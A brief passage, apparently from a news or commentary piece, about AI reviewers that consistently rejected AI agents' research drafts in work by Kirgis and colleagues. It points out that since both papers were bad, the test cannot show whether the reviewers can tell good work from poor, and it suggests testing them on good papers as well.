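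An AI might eventually be trained to judge research as an experienced lead does. The AI reviewers consistently rejected the agents' drafts, which could be an early sign of this, but both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the reviewers were recognising poor work or would have rejected anything. Testing the reviewers on good papers as well would be a simple way to find out.
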